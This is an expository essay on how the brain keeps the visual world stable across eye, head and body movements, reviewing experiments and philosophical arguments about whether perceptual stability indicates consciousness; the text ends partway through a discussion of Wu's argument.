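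In 1996, Heiner Deubel, Werner Schneider and Bridgeman found that people detect a target's displacement much better if the target disappears during the saccade and comes back a moment after the eyes have landed. With blanks of 50 to 300 milliseconds, they could reliably detect displacements as small as a third of a degree across saccades of 6 degrees. This blanking effect implies that the brain has more precise information about the target's position than people normally use. Their poor performance without a blank had at first looked like evidence that the corollary discharge was very imprecise.

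A popular explanation is that the brain assumes by default that the world is stable. It ignores small discrepancies if the target of the eye movement turns up roughly where it should be, but gives them more weight if the target is missing when the eyes land, since something has clearly changed.

Matthias Niemeier and colleagues treated the assumption as a prior, meaning an expectation that the brain combines with its measurement. In a simplified version, both the expected jumps and the errors of measurement follow a bell curve centred on zero. If the measured jump is *m*, the standard deviation of the expected jumps is σₚ and that of the errors is σₘ, the best estimate is:

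perceived jump = *m* × σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₘ²)

If, for illustration, σₚ is 0.25 degrees and σₘ is 0.5 degrees, the estimate is a fifth of the measurement, so an apparent jump of half a degree shrinks to a tenth of a degree. Niemeier's own model uses a prior with a different shape, which reduces the smallest jumps almost to zero.

People are bad at saying whether a target jumped left or right during a saccade, even when they have to choose one. As in the tests of blindsight, reluctance to report a jump should not affect a forced choice. To explain this result, a stability assumption would have to change or discard the information about position before the person makes a judgement.

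Born (2019), in *Saccadic Suppression of Displacement Does Not Reflect a Saccade-Specific Bias*, questioned whether the effect has much to do with saccades. Twenty-eight participants saw a target jump by 0.5 to 3 degrees and clicked on the place where it had started. In one condition, the jump happened during a saccade. In another, participants kept their eyes still while a pattern briefly covered the screen to hide the jump. Their answers fell into two clusters in both conditions, because they either missed the jump completely or saw it and got its size roughly right. They rarely missed it when their eyes were still and no pattern hid it. Blanking the target reduced misses in both the saccade and pattern conditions.

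If the brain assumes stability, it also does so when vision is briefly interrupted and the eyes have not moved. Born offers a simpler explanation. People normally notice a jump because they see something move or suddenly appear. A saccade and the pattern both hide this signal, so people have to compare two remembered positions, which they do poorly. A blank might help because the target's return is conspicuous, or because the blank gives people more time to register where the target was before. The results do not rule out a general assumption of stability, but they make it harder to treat suppression of displacement as a special way of compensating for eye movements.

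### Landmarks

People may also rely on what they see after the saccade. George McConkie and Christopher Currie proposed that before a saccade, the brain stores some features of the object the eyes are about to land on. Afterwards, it searches for that object in a small region near the centre of gaze. If the object is there, the brain treats the whole scene as stable and uses the object as a landmark. The exact size of the eye movement then hardly matters, which would explain why volunteers with weakened eye muscles made errors in the dark but not in a lit room.

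Irwin and Robinson describe some of the evidence. People noticed more often when an object near the target of the saccade moved than when everything except the target moved. In other experiments, an entire picture shifted during the saccade, but only the object near where the eyes landed seemed to have moved. People also noticed more easily that the target had moved if it changed form during the saccade, presumably because the brain no longer treated it as the same object.

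Irwin and Robinson tested whether people keep track of any object besides the target when their eyes move. Six students looked at either two or six coloured circles and made a saccade to the one whose colour they had just been shown. While their eyes were moving, all but one of the circles disappeared, and the students had to say whether the remaining one had moved. Since they did not know which circle would remain, they had to keep track of all of them.

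The table gives the displacement that the students could detect with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.35, which corresponds to 75% correct for someone with no bias towards either answer.

| Circle that remained | Two circles at first | Six circles at first |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the saccade | 0.79 degrees | 0.89 degrees |
| Another circle | 1.88 degrees | 4.71 degrees |

Adding more circles made little difference for the target but a large difference for the others. The last figure is an extrapolation, because no circle moved more than 4 degrees. Irwin and Robinson conclude that people remember the positions of several objects across a saccade, with priority for the target, and that the perception of stability depends on visual working memory, which briefly stores what one has just seen. If so, the brain would remember the positions of a few objects rather than the whole scene in detail, and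 would do so less precisely for objects farther from the target.

Irwin and Robinson also found that a blank after the saccade made people worse at saying whether a circle had moved, and they more often reported a jump when there had been none. This does not necessarily contradict the blanking effect, which earlier researchers had found mostly when people judged the direction of a jump. The false reports may even be expected if the brain normally hides its own errors by assuming that objects stay still. Once the blank has weakened that assumption, the error of half a degree could become visible, and a still circle would seem to move. The false reports may also just be guesses.

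According to *Actions as perceptual experiments*, when researchers move a target during a saccade and the person does not notice, the sensorimotor system still detects that the eyes have landed in the wrong place relative to the target. If this happens repeatedly, later saccades gradually become longer or shorter. This matters for the stability indicator because an animal whose eye movements adjust to a displaced object may not have perceived the displacement.

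### Why people do not see the sweep

The motion of the image during a saccade is a different problem because it is fast and affects the whole retina. People who look at their own eyes in a mirror cannot see them move. *Comparing masking and habituation roles in saccadic omission of stimuli* distinguishes active from passive explanations. In an active explanation, a corollary discharge signals to visual areas that the eyes are about to move, and these areas then process the resulting motion differently. In a passive explanation, no such signal is needed because the sharp images before and after the saccade mask the brief smear between them.

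There is evidence both that the brain suppresses some visual signals during saccades and that the images before and after a saccade mask the motion between them. In 1994, David Burr, Concetta Morrone and John Ross found that during saccades people became much less sensitive to coarse patterns of light and dark, but not to patterns that differed only in colour. Such selective suppression would be useful, since coarse patterns of light and dark remain the most visible when an image moves fast. But a brief motion is also harder to see when the eyes are still if stationary images come immediately before and after it.

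*Lawful kinematics link eye movements to the limits of high-speed perception* extends the passive explanation with five experiments. A high-speed projector moved a stimulus the way a saccade would move it across the retina, while participants kept their eyes still. How well they could see the stimulus depended on how closely its speed, duration and distance matched those of a saccade, and also reflected differences between individual participants' saccades. A simple model of early visual processing reproduced the results. Vision may therefore be poorly suited to seeing the kind of motion that saccades cause, whether or not a saccade is taking place.

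### Slow drift

Even when people try to keep their eyes still, their gaze drifts slowly, which moves the image across the retina. A corollary discharge could in principle correct for this too. In 2010, Martina Poletti, Chiara Listorti and Michele Rucci tested the idea with a display that tracked observers' eyes and changed the image to separate the eye's drift from the image motion it normally causes. What observers saw depended on motion on the retina, not on any separate signal about the drift. Poletti and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why a single point of light in a dark room seems to wander. With nothing else in view, the brain cannot distinguish the drift of the eye from the motion of the light.

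People can therefore perceive a stable world without adding eye position to retinal position. When the eye drifts slowly, the pattern of motion on the retina seems to be enough, because drift moves the images of all stationary objects together. David Arathorn and colleagues examined this in 2013 by tracking the retina with a scanning instrument and projecting small images onto it that moved in response to the eye. People saw an image move unless it slid in the direction that drift would have carried a stationary object's image, in which case they saw it as still, even when it slid farther than that object's image would have.

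## How do we tell an object's motion from our own?

When the eyes turn, the images of near and far objects shift by the same angle, so one correction works for the whole scene. But when the body moves from place to place, the images of near objects shift more than those of far ones. To correct for a step to the side, the brain must account for each object's distance as well as the body's movement.

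For someone walking in a straight line past a stationary object, the speed of the object's image is:

angular speed = walking speed × sin(angle between object and heading) ÷ distance

If the walking speed is in metres per second and the distance in metres, the answer is in radians per second (a radian is about 57 degrees). At 1 metre per second, an object 2 metres directly to the side sweeps backwards at half a radian, or about 29 degrees, per second. An object 4 metres to the side moves at half that rate, about 14 degrees per second. An object 2 metres away but only 30 degrees from the heading also moves at about 14 degrees per second, because the sine of 30 degrees is a half. The image of an object straight ahead grows but does not shift sideways.

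The same image speed can therefore have several causes. An image that moves at 29 degrees per second could come from a lamp-post 2 metres away, or from a person 4 metres away who is walking in the opposite direction at the same speed. Misjudging distance can also make a still object seem to move. If the walker thought the lamp-post was 2.5 metres away, where its image would move at only 23 degrees per second, the extra 6 degrees per second would make it seem to slide backwards at a quarter of a metre per second.

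### Signals about self-motion

Vision provides much of the information about how the body is moving. Optic flow is the pattern of image motion that self-motion creates across the retina. When people move straight forward and look where they are going, the flow spreads outwards from the point they are heading for. Optic flow can also mislead. *Perceptual assessment of environmental stability modulates postural sway* (2018) quotes William James's description of the train illusion, in which the train alongside pulls out of the station and passengers think their own train is moving. The illusion disappears as soon as they glimpse part of the station.

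The balance organs of the inner ear give independent evidence of our own motion. *Multisensory integration in visuospatial recalibration* (Bayer, 2023) explains that the semicircular canals respond to angular acceleration, such as the start of a head turn, while the saccule and utricle respond to linear acceleration and gravity. Because these organs respond to changes in speed, they cannot distinguish a smooth train ride from standing still, which is partly why the train illusion works. The muscles and joints also signal how the neck and limbs are moving. People who move themselves have a corollary discharge as well, which passengers lack.

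Eye movements also help us sense our own motion, because a person who slides 10 centimetres sideways has to turn their eyes about 11 degrees to keep looking at a stationary object 50 centimetres away. Clemens, Selen and colleagues (2017), in *Eye Movements in Darkness Modulate Self-Motion Perception*, moved eight people sideways on a motorised sled in the dark and asked them to compare the lengths of two movements. When the light they were looking at travelled with them, so that their eyes did not have to turn, the movement seemed shorter than when the light stayed in place. In a model that used only signals from the eyes and the balance organs, the eyes had a weight of about 25%.

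The participants' brains seem to have treated the light as stationary even when it was moving. The process is somewhat circular because the brain uses apparently stationary objects to estimate its own movement, and uses that estimate to judge which objects are stationary.

### Subtracting the flow

An object's motion on the retina is the sum of two parts, one caused by the observer's movement and the other by the object's own. In 2005, Simon Rushton and Paul Warren proposed that the visual system works out the first part from the optic flow and subtracts it, a process they called flow parsing. Suppose a dog is 2 metres to the side of someone walking at 1 metre per second, and its image moves backwards at 20 degrees per second. The image of a stationary object there would move backwards at 29 degrees per second. The difference is 9 degrees per second forwards, so the dog must be moving forwards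 at about 0.3 metres per second.

*The Primary Role of Flow Processing in the Identification of Scene-Relative Object Movement* (2018) summarises the case for this hypothesis. People can use retinal motion alone to judge how an object moves relative to the scene, and early experiments in the dark found that non-visual signals about self-motion played only a limited role.

Flow parsing also explains an illusion called induced motion. If the background moves while the observer stays still, the subtraction gives the wrong answer, and a stationary object seems to move in the opposite direction, as the moon does when clouds drift past it. *Target motion misjudgments reflect a misperception of the background* (2023) describes this explanation. Monkeys make similar errors. In *Optic flow parsing in the macaque monkey* (2020), macaques learned to report the direction of a moving object while the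 display simulated self-motion, and their answers were biased in the way that subtraction predicts.

The subtraction seems to be incomplete when people have only visual information. *Accuracy and Tuning of Flow Parsing for Visual Perception of Object Motion During Self-Motion* (2017) found that people subtracted less than the full flow in every display. If someone subtracted only 80%, the lamp-post 2 metres away would seem to slide backwards at about 6 degrees per second.

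Walking provides additional signals, which may be part of the reason this does not happen in the street. In *The accuracy of object motion perception during locomotion* (2023), people wearing virtual-reality headsets judged the path of a moving object. Their judgements were biased when the headset only simulated their movement, but accurate when they actually walked. Non-visual signals may therefore matter more than the experiments in the dark suggested, at least in combination with optic flow.

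The brain may also have a simpler way to detect some moving objects. The slight difference between the two eyes' images indicates how far away an object is, and that distance determines how fast its image should move as the observer passes if the object is still. If the image moves at another speed, the object is probably moving. The brain can make this comparison for a single object without analysing the flow across the whole scene, and some cells in the monkey's visual cortex are sensitive to this mismatch.

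### Weighing whether an object is stationary

However the brain does the subtraction, something is usually left over, either because the object is moving or because the measurements contain errors. Causal inference means weighing these explanations by how probable they are.

Suppose that of every 100 objects a person passes, 80 are stationary and 20 are moving. Measurement errors leave a large remainder for 5% of the stationary objects, which is 4 objects. Real motion leaves a large remainder for 80% of the moving ones, which is 16. When the remainder is large, the probability that the object is stationary is therefore:

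4 ÷ (4 + 16) = 20%

Of the 80 objects with small remainders, 76 are stationary and 4 are moving, so an object with a small remainder is 95% likely to be stationary. The best policy is then to treat small remainders as errors and see the object as still. This policy is a form of the stability assumption that researchers have used to explain why people miss jumps during saccades. It will sometimes hide real motion, as it does for the 4 moving objects.

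*Causal inference accounts for heading perception in the presence of object motion* (Dokka, Park and colleagues, 2019) tested a further prediction, that people who mistake a slowly moving object for a stationary one should misjudge their heading, or direction of travel. The motion of a stationary object's image is evidence about the observer's heading, but the observer should discount that evidence if the object is moving. In a virtual scene, participants reported both their heading and whether an object was stationary. Both answers depended on the object's speed, and heading errors were smaller when participants perceived the object as moving.

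People also seem to use what they saw before they started to move. *Environmental motion presented ahead of self-motion modulates heading direction estimation* (2025) varied the motion of the surroundings before the observer moved, while controlling for what the observer saw during the movement. The earlier motion systematically changed the direction in which people thought they were heading. The best-fitting model included both the possibility that the surroundings were still moving as before and the possibility that they were not, as well as the uncertainty of the sensory signals. A model that used only the more probable explanation fitted worse, as did one that left out the uncertainty.

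However, causal inference may not describe every situation. *Effects of visual cues on scene-relative object motion judgments and concurrent heading estimation from optic flow* (2025) found that people judged object motion and heading separately. If so, someone may correctly see that an object is moving and still misjudge their own heading because of it.

### How much motion passes as stationary?

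*The measurement of the constancy of visual direction and of its adaptation* (Wallach and Kravitz, 1965) describes a method that the psychologist Hans Wallach and his colleagues developed to measure how accurately people allow for their own head movements. The participant wore a helmet connected to a mirror, which reflected a projected scene onto a screen. When the participant turned their head, the mirror shifted the scene by an adjustable fraction of the turn. The "range of immobility" was Wallach's term for the range of shifts at which people still saw the scene as stationary.

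According to *Sensitivity to Scene Motion for Phases of Head Yaws* (2008), Wallach concluded in 1987 that healthy people see a scene as unstable once it moves by more than 2–3% of the head's movement, whether with the head or against it. For a head turn of 15 degrees, that threshold is less than half a degree.

Experiments with headsets have found much greater tolerance. To make a virtual room look fixed, a headset must move the picture opposite to the head. The ratio of the picture's speed to the head's speed is the gain, and at a gain of 1 the room is stationary. *Perceiving a stable world during active rotational and translational head movements* (2005) measured which gains people accept as compatible with a stable world when they turn their heads and when they move them from side to side. In earlier research, people saw scenes as stable at gains between about 0.8 and 1.4.

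Halow, Liu and colleagues give a more precise figure in *Motor Signals Mediate Stationarity Perception*. Twenty people turned their heads about 15 degrees in a second while looking at a cloud of dots, then said whether the dots had drifted with their head or against it. In the best condition, the scene had to move about 25% too fast or too slow before people reliably noticed. This is a drift of almost 4 degrees during a turn, roughly ten times Wallach's figure.

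Wallach relied on people's judgement that a scene was unstable, whereas Halow and colleagues made them choose a direction. A forced choice should, if anything, give the smaller figure, because it isn't affected by how cautious people are about calling a scene unstable. The displays and movements probably explain most of the difference in results. For example, the dots contained no obvious landmarks, and the picture lagged 27 milliseconds behind the head. To find out whether an animal or patient has an unusually high threshold, an experimenter will therefore need to test healthy subjects with the same equipment.

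The point at which a scene looks still can also change with experience. Wallach and Kravitz found that people adapted rapidly to goggles that made everything look smaller. Once people have adapted to a scene that shifts as they turn their heads, a stationary object seems to move. Bayer likewise concludes that the brain constantly recalibrates what it expects to see when the body moves. Some people feel nausea and dizziness during their first few days with new glasses. Hwang and Peli (2014), in *Instability of the perceived world while watching 3D stereoscopic imagery*, attribute this to unfamiliar patterns of flow and note that the symptoms subside as the wearer adapts.

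### Active and passive movement

Halow and colleagues also tested whether it matters who produces the movement. They recorded each participant's head turns and later reproduced them by rotating the participant's whole body in a chair, with the head strapped in place. The balance organs received almost the same stimulation, but the participant did not use the neck muscles.

People were less precise when the chair turned them. They were also less accurate, because a scene that moved slightly too slowly for the turn looked stationary. The researchers think people underestimate a passive turn. The experiment does not show which missing signal was responsible, because the chair removed both the command to the neck muscles and the feedback from them.

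Self-motion can change the shape that people see. The same moving image can come from a shape that is fixed in space or from a different shape that is turning. Wexler, Panerai and colleagues (2001), in *Self-motion and the perception of stationary objects*, compared observers whose own movement produced the changing image with observers who stayed still and were shown the same image. The two groups saw different three-dimensional structures. Since the images were the same, the difference must have come from non-visual information about self-motion.

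Researchers had assumed that the visual system looks for a rigid object, one whose parts stay the same distance from each other. A turning cube is as rigid as a stationary one, but Wexler and colleagues found that the visual system treats objects differently if they are also stationary relative to the ground. A follow-up paper, *The stationarity hypothesis*, describes this criterion as allocentric, meaning that it concerns an object's position in its surroundings and not only relative to the observer. The brain therefore uses the assumption that objects stay still to infer their shape as well as their motion.

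### The expanding room

The assumption that the world is stable can hide large changes. In Glennerster, Tcheang and colleagues' *Humans ignore motion and stereo cues in favor of a fictional stable world* (2006), people walked across a virtual room and did not notice that it grew or shrank by a factor of up to four. The room scaled around a point midway between their eyes, so the size and distance of everything in it changed in the same proportion, and no single image could show the change. But people could have detected it from the difference between their two eyes' images, or from how the images changed as they walked.

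The change is ambiguous because image speed depends on both the wall's distance and the person's walking speed. For someone walking at 1 metre per second, the image of a wall 2 metres to the side sweeps by at 29 degrees per second. If the wall moves to 4 metres, the image slows to 14 degrees per second, but it would also slow to that speed if the wall stayed at 2 metres and the person walked at half a metre per second. Glennerster and colleagues conclude that people are more willing to adjust their estimate of how far they have walked, or of how far apart their eyes are, than to accept that the room has changed size. According to a news report on BioEd Online, any participants who noticed something odd felt that their strides were getting longer or shorter.

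The illusion also led participants to misjudge a cube's size by a factor of two to four when they compared it with a cube they had seen earlier in another part of the room.

Rauschecker, Solomon and Glennerster (2006), in *Stereo and Motion Parallax Cues in Human 3D Vision*, tried to correct the error through training. The room varied between 1.5 by 1.75 metres and 6 by 7 metres, and observers learned after each comparison whether they had been right. Their errors shrank overall, but they began to misjudge cubes at different distances in a room that did not change. They had apparently found a strategy that improved their scores without gaining the information they needed. Only five observers took part, two of them authors, but all five said throughout that the room looked the same size.

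The same people could detect the change when they walked through a virtual wall from a small room into a large one. The equipment therefore provided enough information, and people could use that information when they had no reason to assume they were still in the same room.

Svarverud, Gilson and Glennerster (2012), in *A Demonstration of ‘Broken’ Visual Space*, tested whether the room people see has a consistent layout. Participants compared the distances of two squares shown one after the other, and on half the trials the room changed size in between. From these comparisons, the researchers calculated how far away one square had to be to match another by way of an intermediate square. The answer depended on whether the intermediate square was in the middle of the room or near a wall, as if converting pounds to yen through dollars gave a different amount than through euros. The difference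 was in the same direction in all 13 sets of results.

No single three-dimensional layout can fit these judgements, even though the participants believed that they were in one stable room throughout. Pennartz's idea of a unified situational survey may still hold, in the sense that everything seems to belong to the same scene. But if so, the survey need not work like an accurate scale model, and a test of perceptual stability should not require an animal to judge every distance consistently.

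### Measuring stability without words

Many of these methods could work with subjects that cannot speak. An animal could learn to press one lever when a scene drifts with its head and another when the scene drifts against it. The experimenter could then vary the gain to find where the animal treats the scene as stationary and how much drift it tolerates. The scene would stay in view throughout, unlike Helen's tape, so forgetting could not explain a failure.

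The experimenter would need to rule out that the animal was just responding to motion on its retina. One control would be to produce the same retinal motion while the animal was moving and while it was still. An animal that takes its own motion into account should give different answers in the two cases. If it was also less precise when a rotating platform moved it, as people were in the chair, it would probably be using signals from its own movements.

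Memory tasks can reveal errors in a similar way. In *Visual stability across combined eye and body motion* (2012), a machine moved people from side to side while they looked at a stationary light. A target appeared briefly in front of the light or behind it, and about 0.8 seconds later people said whether a flash was to the left or right of where the target had been. The direction and size of their errors depended on where they were looking and where the target was. Underestimating their own movement could explain this pattern, but a preference for answering "left" or "right" could not.

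Some measures require no judgement about the object. The study of postural sway found that how much people sway depends on whether they perceive their surroundings as stable. Sway would be easy to measure in an animal that stands still, but reflexes also control posture, so a change in sway would be weak evidence about what the animal perceives.

Judgements of heading may be more useful. Dokka, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2015), in *Multisensory Integration of Visual and Vestibular Signals Improves Heading Discrimination*, trained macaques to report whether they were heading left or right while an object moved independently through the scene. The object biased their answers much less when they had both visual and balance signals about their own movement than when they had only one. An experimenter could vary the object's speed and test for the pattern that causal inference predicts. Slow objects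 should distort the reported heading, and fast ones should distort it less because the animal no longer treats them as part of the stationary scene.

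## Why might a stable world require consciousness?

Fruit flies cancel the visual effects of their own turns, and the calculation that keeps a cup in place across a saccade is simple arithmetic. Keeping the world stable therefore does not seem to require consciousness. Anyone who treats perceptual stability as evidence of consciousness needs an argument about what a stable world is for, or about what it means to perceive one.

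### Pennartz on planning

Pennartz and colleagues start from the biological function of consciousness. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Complex decisions depend on many things at once, and on how those things are arranged in space and time.
2. Such decisions would be extremely difficult without a survey that gives a quick grasp of the whole situation.
3. Blinks and eye movements would disrupt the survey if the brain did not correct for them.
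4. Conscious experience is such a survey.
5. Behaviour that reveals a corrected survey is therefore evidence of consciousness.

Pulling a hand away from a candle flame takes only one stimulus and one response. An animal choosing a route to food, however, has to weigh the value of the food against the effort of getting there and consider objects that have no value in themselves. A log may be an obstacle on the way to a distant goal, or useful if the goal changes.

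Pennartz and colleagues link complex decisions to a survey, but they say only that consciousness supports such decisions, not that it is necessary for them. They concede that an animal could in principle anticipate the outcome of an action, or learn a model of what its actions lead to, without being conscious. They also think that the human brain has both conscious and unconscious models. We are aware of the dish of food in front of us, but not of whatever model the brain has of the hidden causes that brought it there. Having a useful world model is therefore not enough for consciousness.

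The argument depends mostly on the claim that experience is the survey. A sceptic may object that neurons alone guide behaviour and that experience is a by-product. Pennartz and colleagues reply that if the neurons worked without producing a survey, the organism would have to grope in the dark and could manage little beyond reflexes and habits. They add that the brain systems most closely tied to conscious sensing use a lot of energy, which suggests that they have a function.

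This reply shows that a survey is useful, but not that anyone has to experience it, unless one already accepts that having a survey and being conscious are the same thing. The sceptic can agree that the neurons produce a survey and that the animal plans with it, and still ask why there is something it is like to have it. In *What is neurorepresentationalism?*, Pennartz grants that predictive processing alone does not explain why there is experience. His answer is that experience emerges from representations at many levels, but this is a hypothesis about the brain, and watching an animal move could hardly confirm it.

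Dreams also limit the argument. Pennartz and colleagues count dreaming as conscious, but a dreamer is not correcting a view of the bedroom for their eye movements. Correction for self-motion therefore seems to be a feature of conscious perception of one's surroundings, not of consciousness in general.

### Merker on moving animals

Self-motion is more central to the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's argument in *The liabilities of mobility* (2005). Merker points out that we are aware of a stable world in which to act, but not of the computations that extract it from the signals of moving eyes, head and limbs, or of the thousands of muscle movements with which we pursue our goals. He infers that consciousness arose because it helped mobile animals with centralised brains to make decisions, and that it is very old.

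Merker (2007) argues in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* that once the ancestors of vertebrates evolved eyes that turn in their sockets, vision no longer lined up with the other senses. An animal also has to decide what to do next, which means choosing a target, an action and a need to satisfy. These choices depend on each other. For example, the nearest fruit may be a poor choice for an animal that is already running the other way, or that is more thirsty than hungry.

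Merker's argument can be put in four steps:

1. A mobile animal has to separate the changes in its input that it causes itself from changes in the world.
2. It also has to weigh targets, actions and needs against each other quickly.
3. An efficient way to do both is to simulate a movable body within a world that stays still as the body moves, and to let the animal's needs influence what it does there.
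4. A simulation with this structure is a conscious mode of functioning.

*The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self* (Merker, 2013) describes one advantage of such a simulation. If a bird is 30 degrees to the left of where someone is looking, the angle they perceive is also the angle through which their gaze has to turn to face the bird. As they turn, they experience their head as moving and their surroundings as stationary, because the simulation shifts its record of the surroundings to compensate for the turn.

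Breathing offers some support for Merker's idea that consciousness contains what is relevant to the next action. An animal doesn't notice its breathing while its blood gases stay within normal limits, but it panics when they don't and it urgently needs to act. However, people are also conscious of many things that are relevant to no decision, such as the hum of a refrigerator.

Merker and Pennartz disagree about the role of the cortex. In 2007 Merker located the basic system in the upper brainstem, especially the roof of the midbrain, and argued that children born without a cerebral cortex are conscious. In *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, Coenen (2007) accepted that the midbrain is crucial for being awake, but distinguished wakefulness from phenomenal consciousness. Pennartz and colleagues point to rats without a cortex, which easily got trapped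 on platforms and in alleys. When touched on the shoulder or tail, these rats might turn or rear, but not towards the place touched. Pennartz and colleagues regard these observations as consistent with the loss of a situational survey, but not as proof of it.

An experiment on cats shows why such losses are hard to interpret. Merker recounts that removing the visual areas on one side of a cat's cortex makes the cat stop responding to anything it sees on the opposite side. If a surgeon then also removes the superior colliculus on the side opposite the cortical damage, the cat can again turn towards moving objects on the side it had ignored. The first operation had evidently disabled a midbrain system that could still work. Something similar may have happened to Helen, whose midbrain was intact. If so, her trouble with the tape would not show that a stable visual world depends on the cortex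 alone.

The step from the simulation to consciousness is the most doubtful one in the argument. Merker supports it by pointing out that the simulation and experience have the same structure, with a body at the centre of a stable world and a point of view inside the head. But something can have the structure of an experience without being one, just as a detailed floor plan has the structure of a house without being a house.

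Klein and Barron (2025) develop Merker's idea in *Phenomenal interface theory*. They openly assume from the start that activity in certain kinds of brain structure is sufficient for consciousness, and then ask what those structures compute. Their main example is a foraging bee, which has to choose between nectar and pollen, save enough energy to get home and avoid predators. To do this, its brain has to correct sensory input for the bee's own movement and for gusts of wind. It also has to combine perception, bodily needs and learned values in a common framework, the "phenomenal interface", which assigns each possible action several expected values instead of a single score. This framework need not be a three-dimensional picture of the world.

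The theory excludes some simple animals, such as the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The worm responds less to food once it is full, but its drives mostly inhibit each other, without a common framework. Klein and Barron also doubt that room-cleaning robots qualify, although these robots move, locate themselves and map their surroundings. They think a system has to solve the problems of self-motion and choice "in the right way", by a transformation like the one brains perform.

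Klein and Barron acknowledge that nobody yet knows what that transformation is. Behaviour can show that a creature has solved the problem of self-motion, but not how it did so. This is less of a problem when judging a monkey, whose brain resembles ours, than a bee, and it is a serious problem when judging machines. *Evolutionary pressures and a stable world for animals and robots*, a commentary on Merker's 2005 paper, had already considered what his argument implies for artificial agents.

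Vallortigara (2021), in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, makes the link to self-motion more direct. He agrees with the philosopher Thomas Reid that the senses make us feel as well as perceive, and with Humphrey that feeling is an internalised evaluative response to signals from the sense organs. He suggests that a corollary discharge could support both feeling and perception if it worked somewhat differently from the classical version. The classical version would then not be enough for feeling, and the usual tests of stability could not distinguish the two.

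### Is there a stable picture at all?

Pennartz and Merker assume that the brain produces a stable representation of the scene. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, reject this. They argue that an internal picture, however detailed, would not explain why there is experience. In their view, seeing is a way of exploring the world, and a creature sees when it has mastered the laws by which its sensory input changes as it moves. For vision, these laws include the shift of the image when the eyes turn and the outward flow when the body moves forward. Hearing follows different laws. Turning the head changes the difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears, but blinking has no effect.

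O'Regan and Noë give the example of a straight horizontal line. If someone looks at the middle of the line and then at a point above it, the line's image on the retina becomes curved, and the pattern of activity it causes in the visual cortex also changes shape. They disagree with the traditional view that the brain has to undo this distortion and keep a corrected copy of the line. If the eyes move along a very long straight line, its image does not change, and this is true however the brain encodes the image. The brain can therefore recognise straightness from how the input changes with movement.

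The same reasoning applies to perceptual stability. When a person moves, a table seems to stay still because its image changes as a stationary table's image should. The person doesn't need a stable inner representation of the table because the outside world, as O'Regan and Noë put it, "serves as its own, external, representation", and they can look again to find out where the table is.

If they are right, the stability indicator cannot detect a stable inner picture, but it could still detect mastery of the laws. An animal with either should notice when a scene moves with its head, so nearly the same tests would work for both.

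Even fairly simple systems can have this kind of mastery. O'Regan and Noë discuss a missile guidance system, which in a sense has mastered how the image of an aircraft changes as the missile speeds up or turns. They hold that visual awareness also requires the perceiver to use this mastery in thinking and planning. A test of stability alone would not show whether the perceiver does so.

The evidence on whether the brain stores a stable scene is mixed. People miss large changes during saccades and while walking through the expanding room, which fits the idea that we don't keep a detailed picture. But people remember the positions of several objects across a saccade, and anyone can look at a cup, close their eyes, step to one side and still point roughly towards it. They can't use the world as their memory with their eyes closed, so the brain must store the cup's position and update it. O'Regan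 and Noë could treat this as part of the mastery their theory describes, but the theory would then differ less from one that includes a sparse world model.

The philosopher Susan Hurley made a related proposal in *Consciousness in Action* (1998). She argued that having a perspective on the world involves keeping track of how one's perceptions and actions depend on each other. This does not require language or a concept of oneself, so animals could do it. She also rejected the view that perception is input to the mind and action is output from it, since what we do can directly affect what we perceive. For example, the commands that the volunteers with weakened eye muscles sent to their eyes affected where they saw a light.

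Hurley's view offers a reason to focus on self-motion. A thermostat affects the temperature it measures, but does not distinguish the warmth it causes from the warmth of a sunny day. An animal that sees a stationary object as stationary while the animal moves does distinguish sensory changes caused by its own movement from those caused by the object's movement. But fruit flies also do this, at least in one reflex, which suggests that some forms of this ability are very simple.

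*The Projective Consciousness Model and Phenomenal Selfhood* makes the stronger proposal that organisation around a point of view is essential to consciousness. This would make a perspective necessary but not sufficient, so an animal that passed a test of stability might still fail to meet other requirements for consciousness.

### Burge on unconscious perception

Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) contains the most direct philosophical challenge to the indicator, although Burge was not writing about it. Burge argues that perception comes to represent a world independent of the perceiver through perceptual constancies, which are capacities to represent something as the same even when the stimulation it causes varies. For example, a person does not seem to shrink as they walk away, and white paper still looks white in the shade. Perceptual stability is a constancy of position.

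Burge distinguishes perception from mere sensitivity. A creature that moves away from light because of the intensity at its skin is sensitive to light, but it need not perceive a lamp. Burge treats constancies as a mark of objective perception because they separate what is due to the object from what is due to the conditions of perceiving it, including the perceiver's own movement. But he holds that such perception can be unconscious, because scientists explain constancies in terms of what the perceiver represents, not what it experiences. He credits some bees and spiders with perception and leaves open whether they are conscious.

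If Burge is right, perceptual stability doesn't logically require consciousness. It could still be an indicator, because it only has to be more common among conscious systems than among unconscious ones. Philosophy can't settle whether it is, but experiments on people might, because people can report what they see. Experiments on bees can't, because whether bees are conscious is one of the questions the indicator is meant to help answer.

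Pennartz would probably reply that a single constancy is not a situational survey, because an isolated mechanism for keeping one object in place does not combine the senses or support planning. If so, unconscious constancy of position would be no more surprising than an unconscious reflex, and would not count against his theory.

The reply helps the theory more than it helps the indicator. If stability can occur without a survey, an observer who finds stability still needs evidence of a survey, which would come from integration across the senses and flexible planning. Stability would mainly serve as a requirement for a survey. If an animal consistently failed to perceive objects as stable, that would be some reason to doubt that it had a survey of the visual scene, but success would be weaker evidence that it had one.

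Stable perception could be somewhat stronger evidence of consciousness if the test required an animal to use it in a more demanding task. Suppose an animal passes a box it has no use for, walks on, and then needs something to climb on. If it turns straight back to the box without having been trained to, it has kept track of an object that did not matter at the time and used its position for a new goal. This is much closer to what Pennartz means by a survey. But even then, the flexible use of the box's position would be stronger evidence of consciousness than the stability itself.

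### Does experience use the same signals as action?

One of the indicator's two signs, reaching for things away from the point of gaze, depends on visual control of movement. Some neuroscientists think the brain controls such movements without consciousness, which would be a problem for the indicator. The visual cortex has two main streams, a ventral one that leads into the temporal lobe and a dorsal one that leads into the parietal lobe. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale proposed that conscious vision comes from the ventral stream, while the dorsal stream guides movement unconsciously. If so, an animal could reach accurately using stable positions that it did not experience.

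Wu, in *Against Division*, uses the stability of the visual world to argue against this separation:

1. Visual experience is egocentric, meaning that it presents things in relation to the observer.
2. This egocentric character involves spatial constancy, in which seen objects keep their places as the eyes move.
3. The dorsal stream serves spatial constancy.
4. The dorsal stream therefore serves a feature of visual experience.

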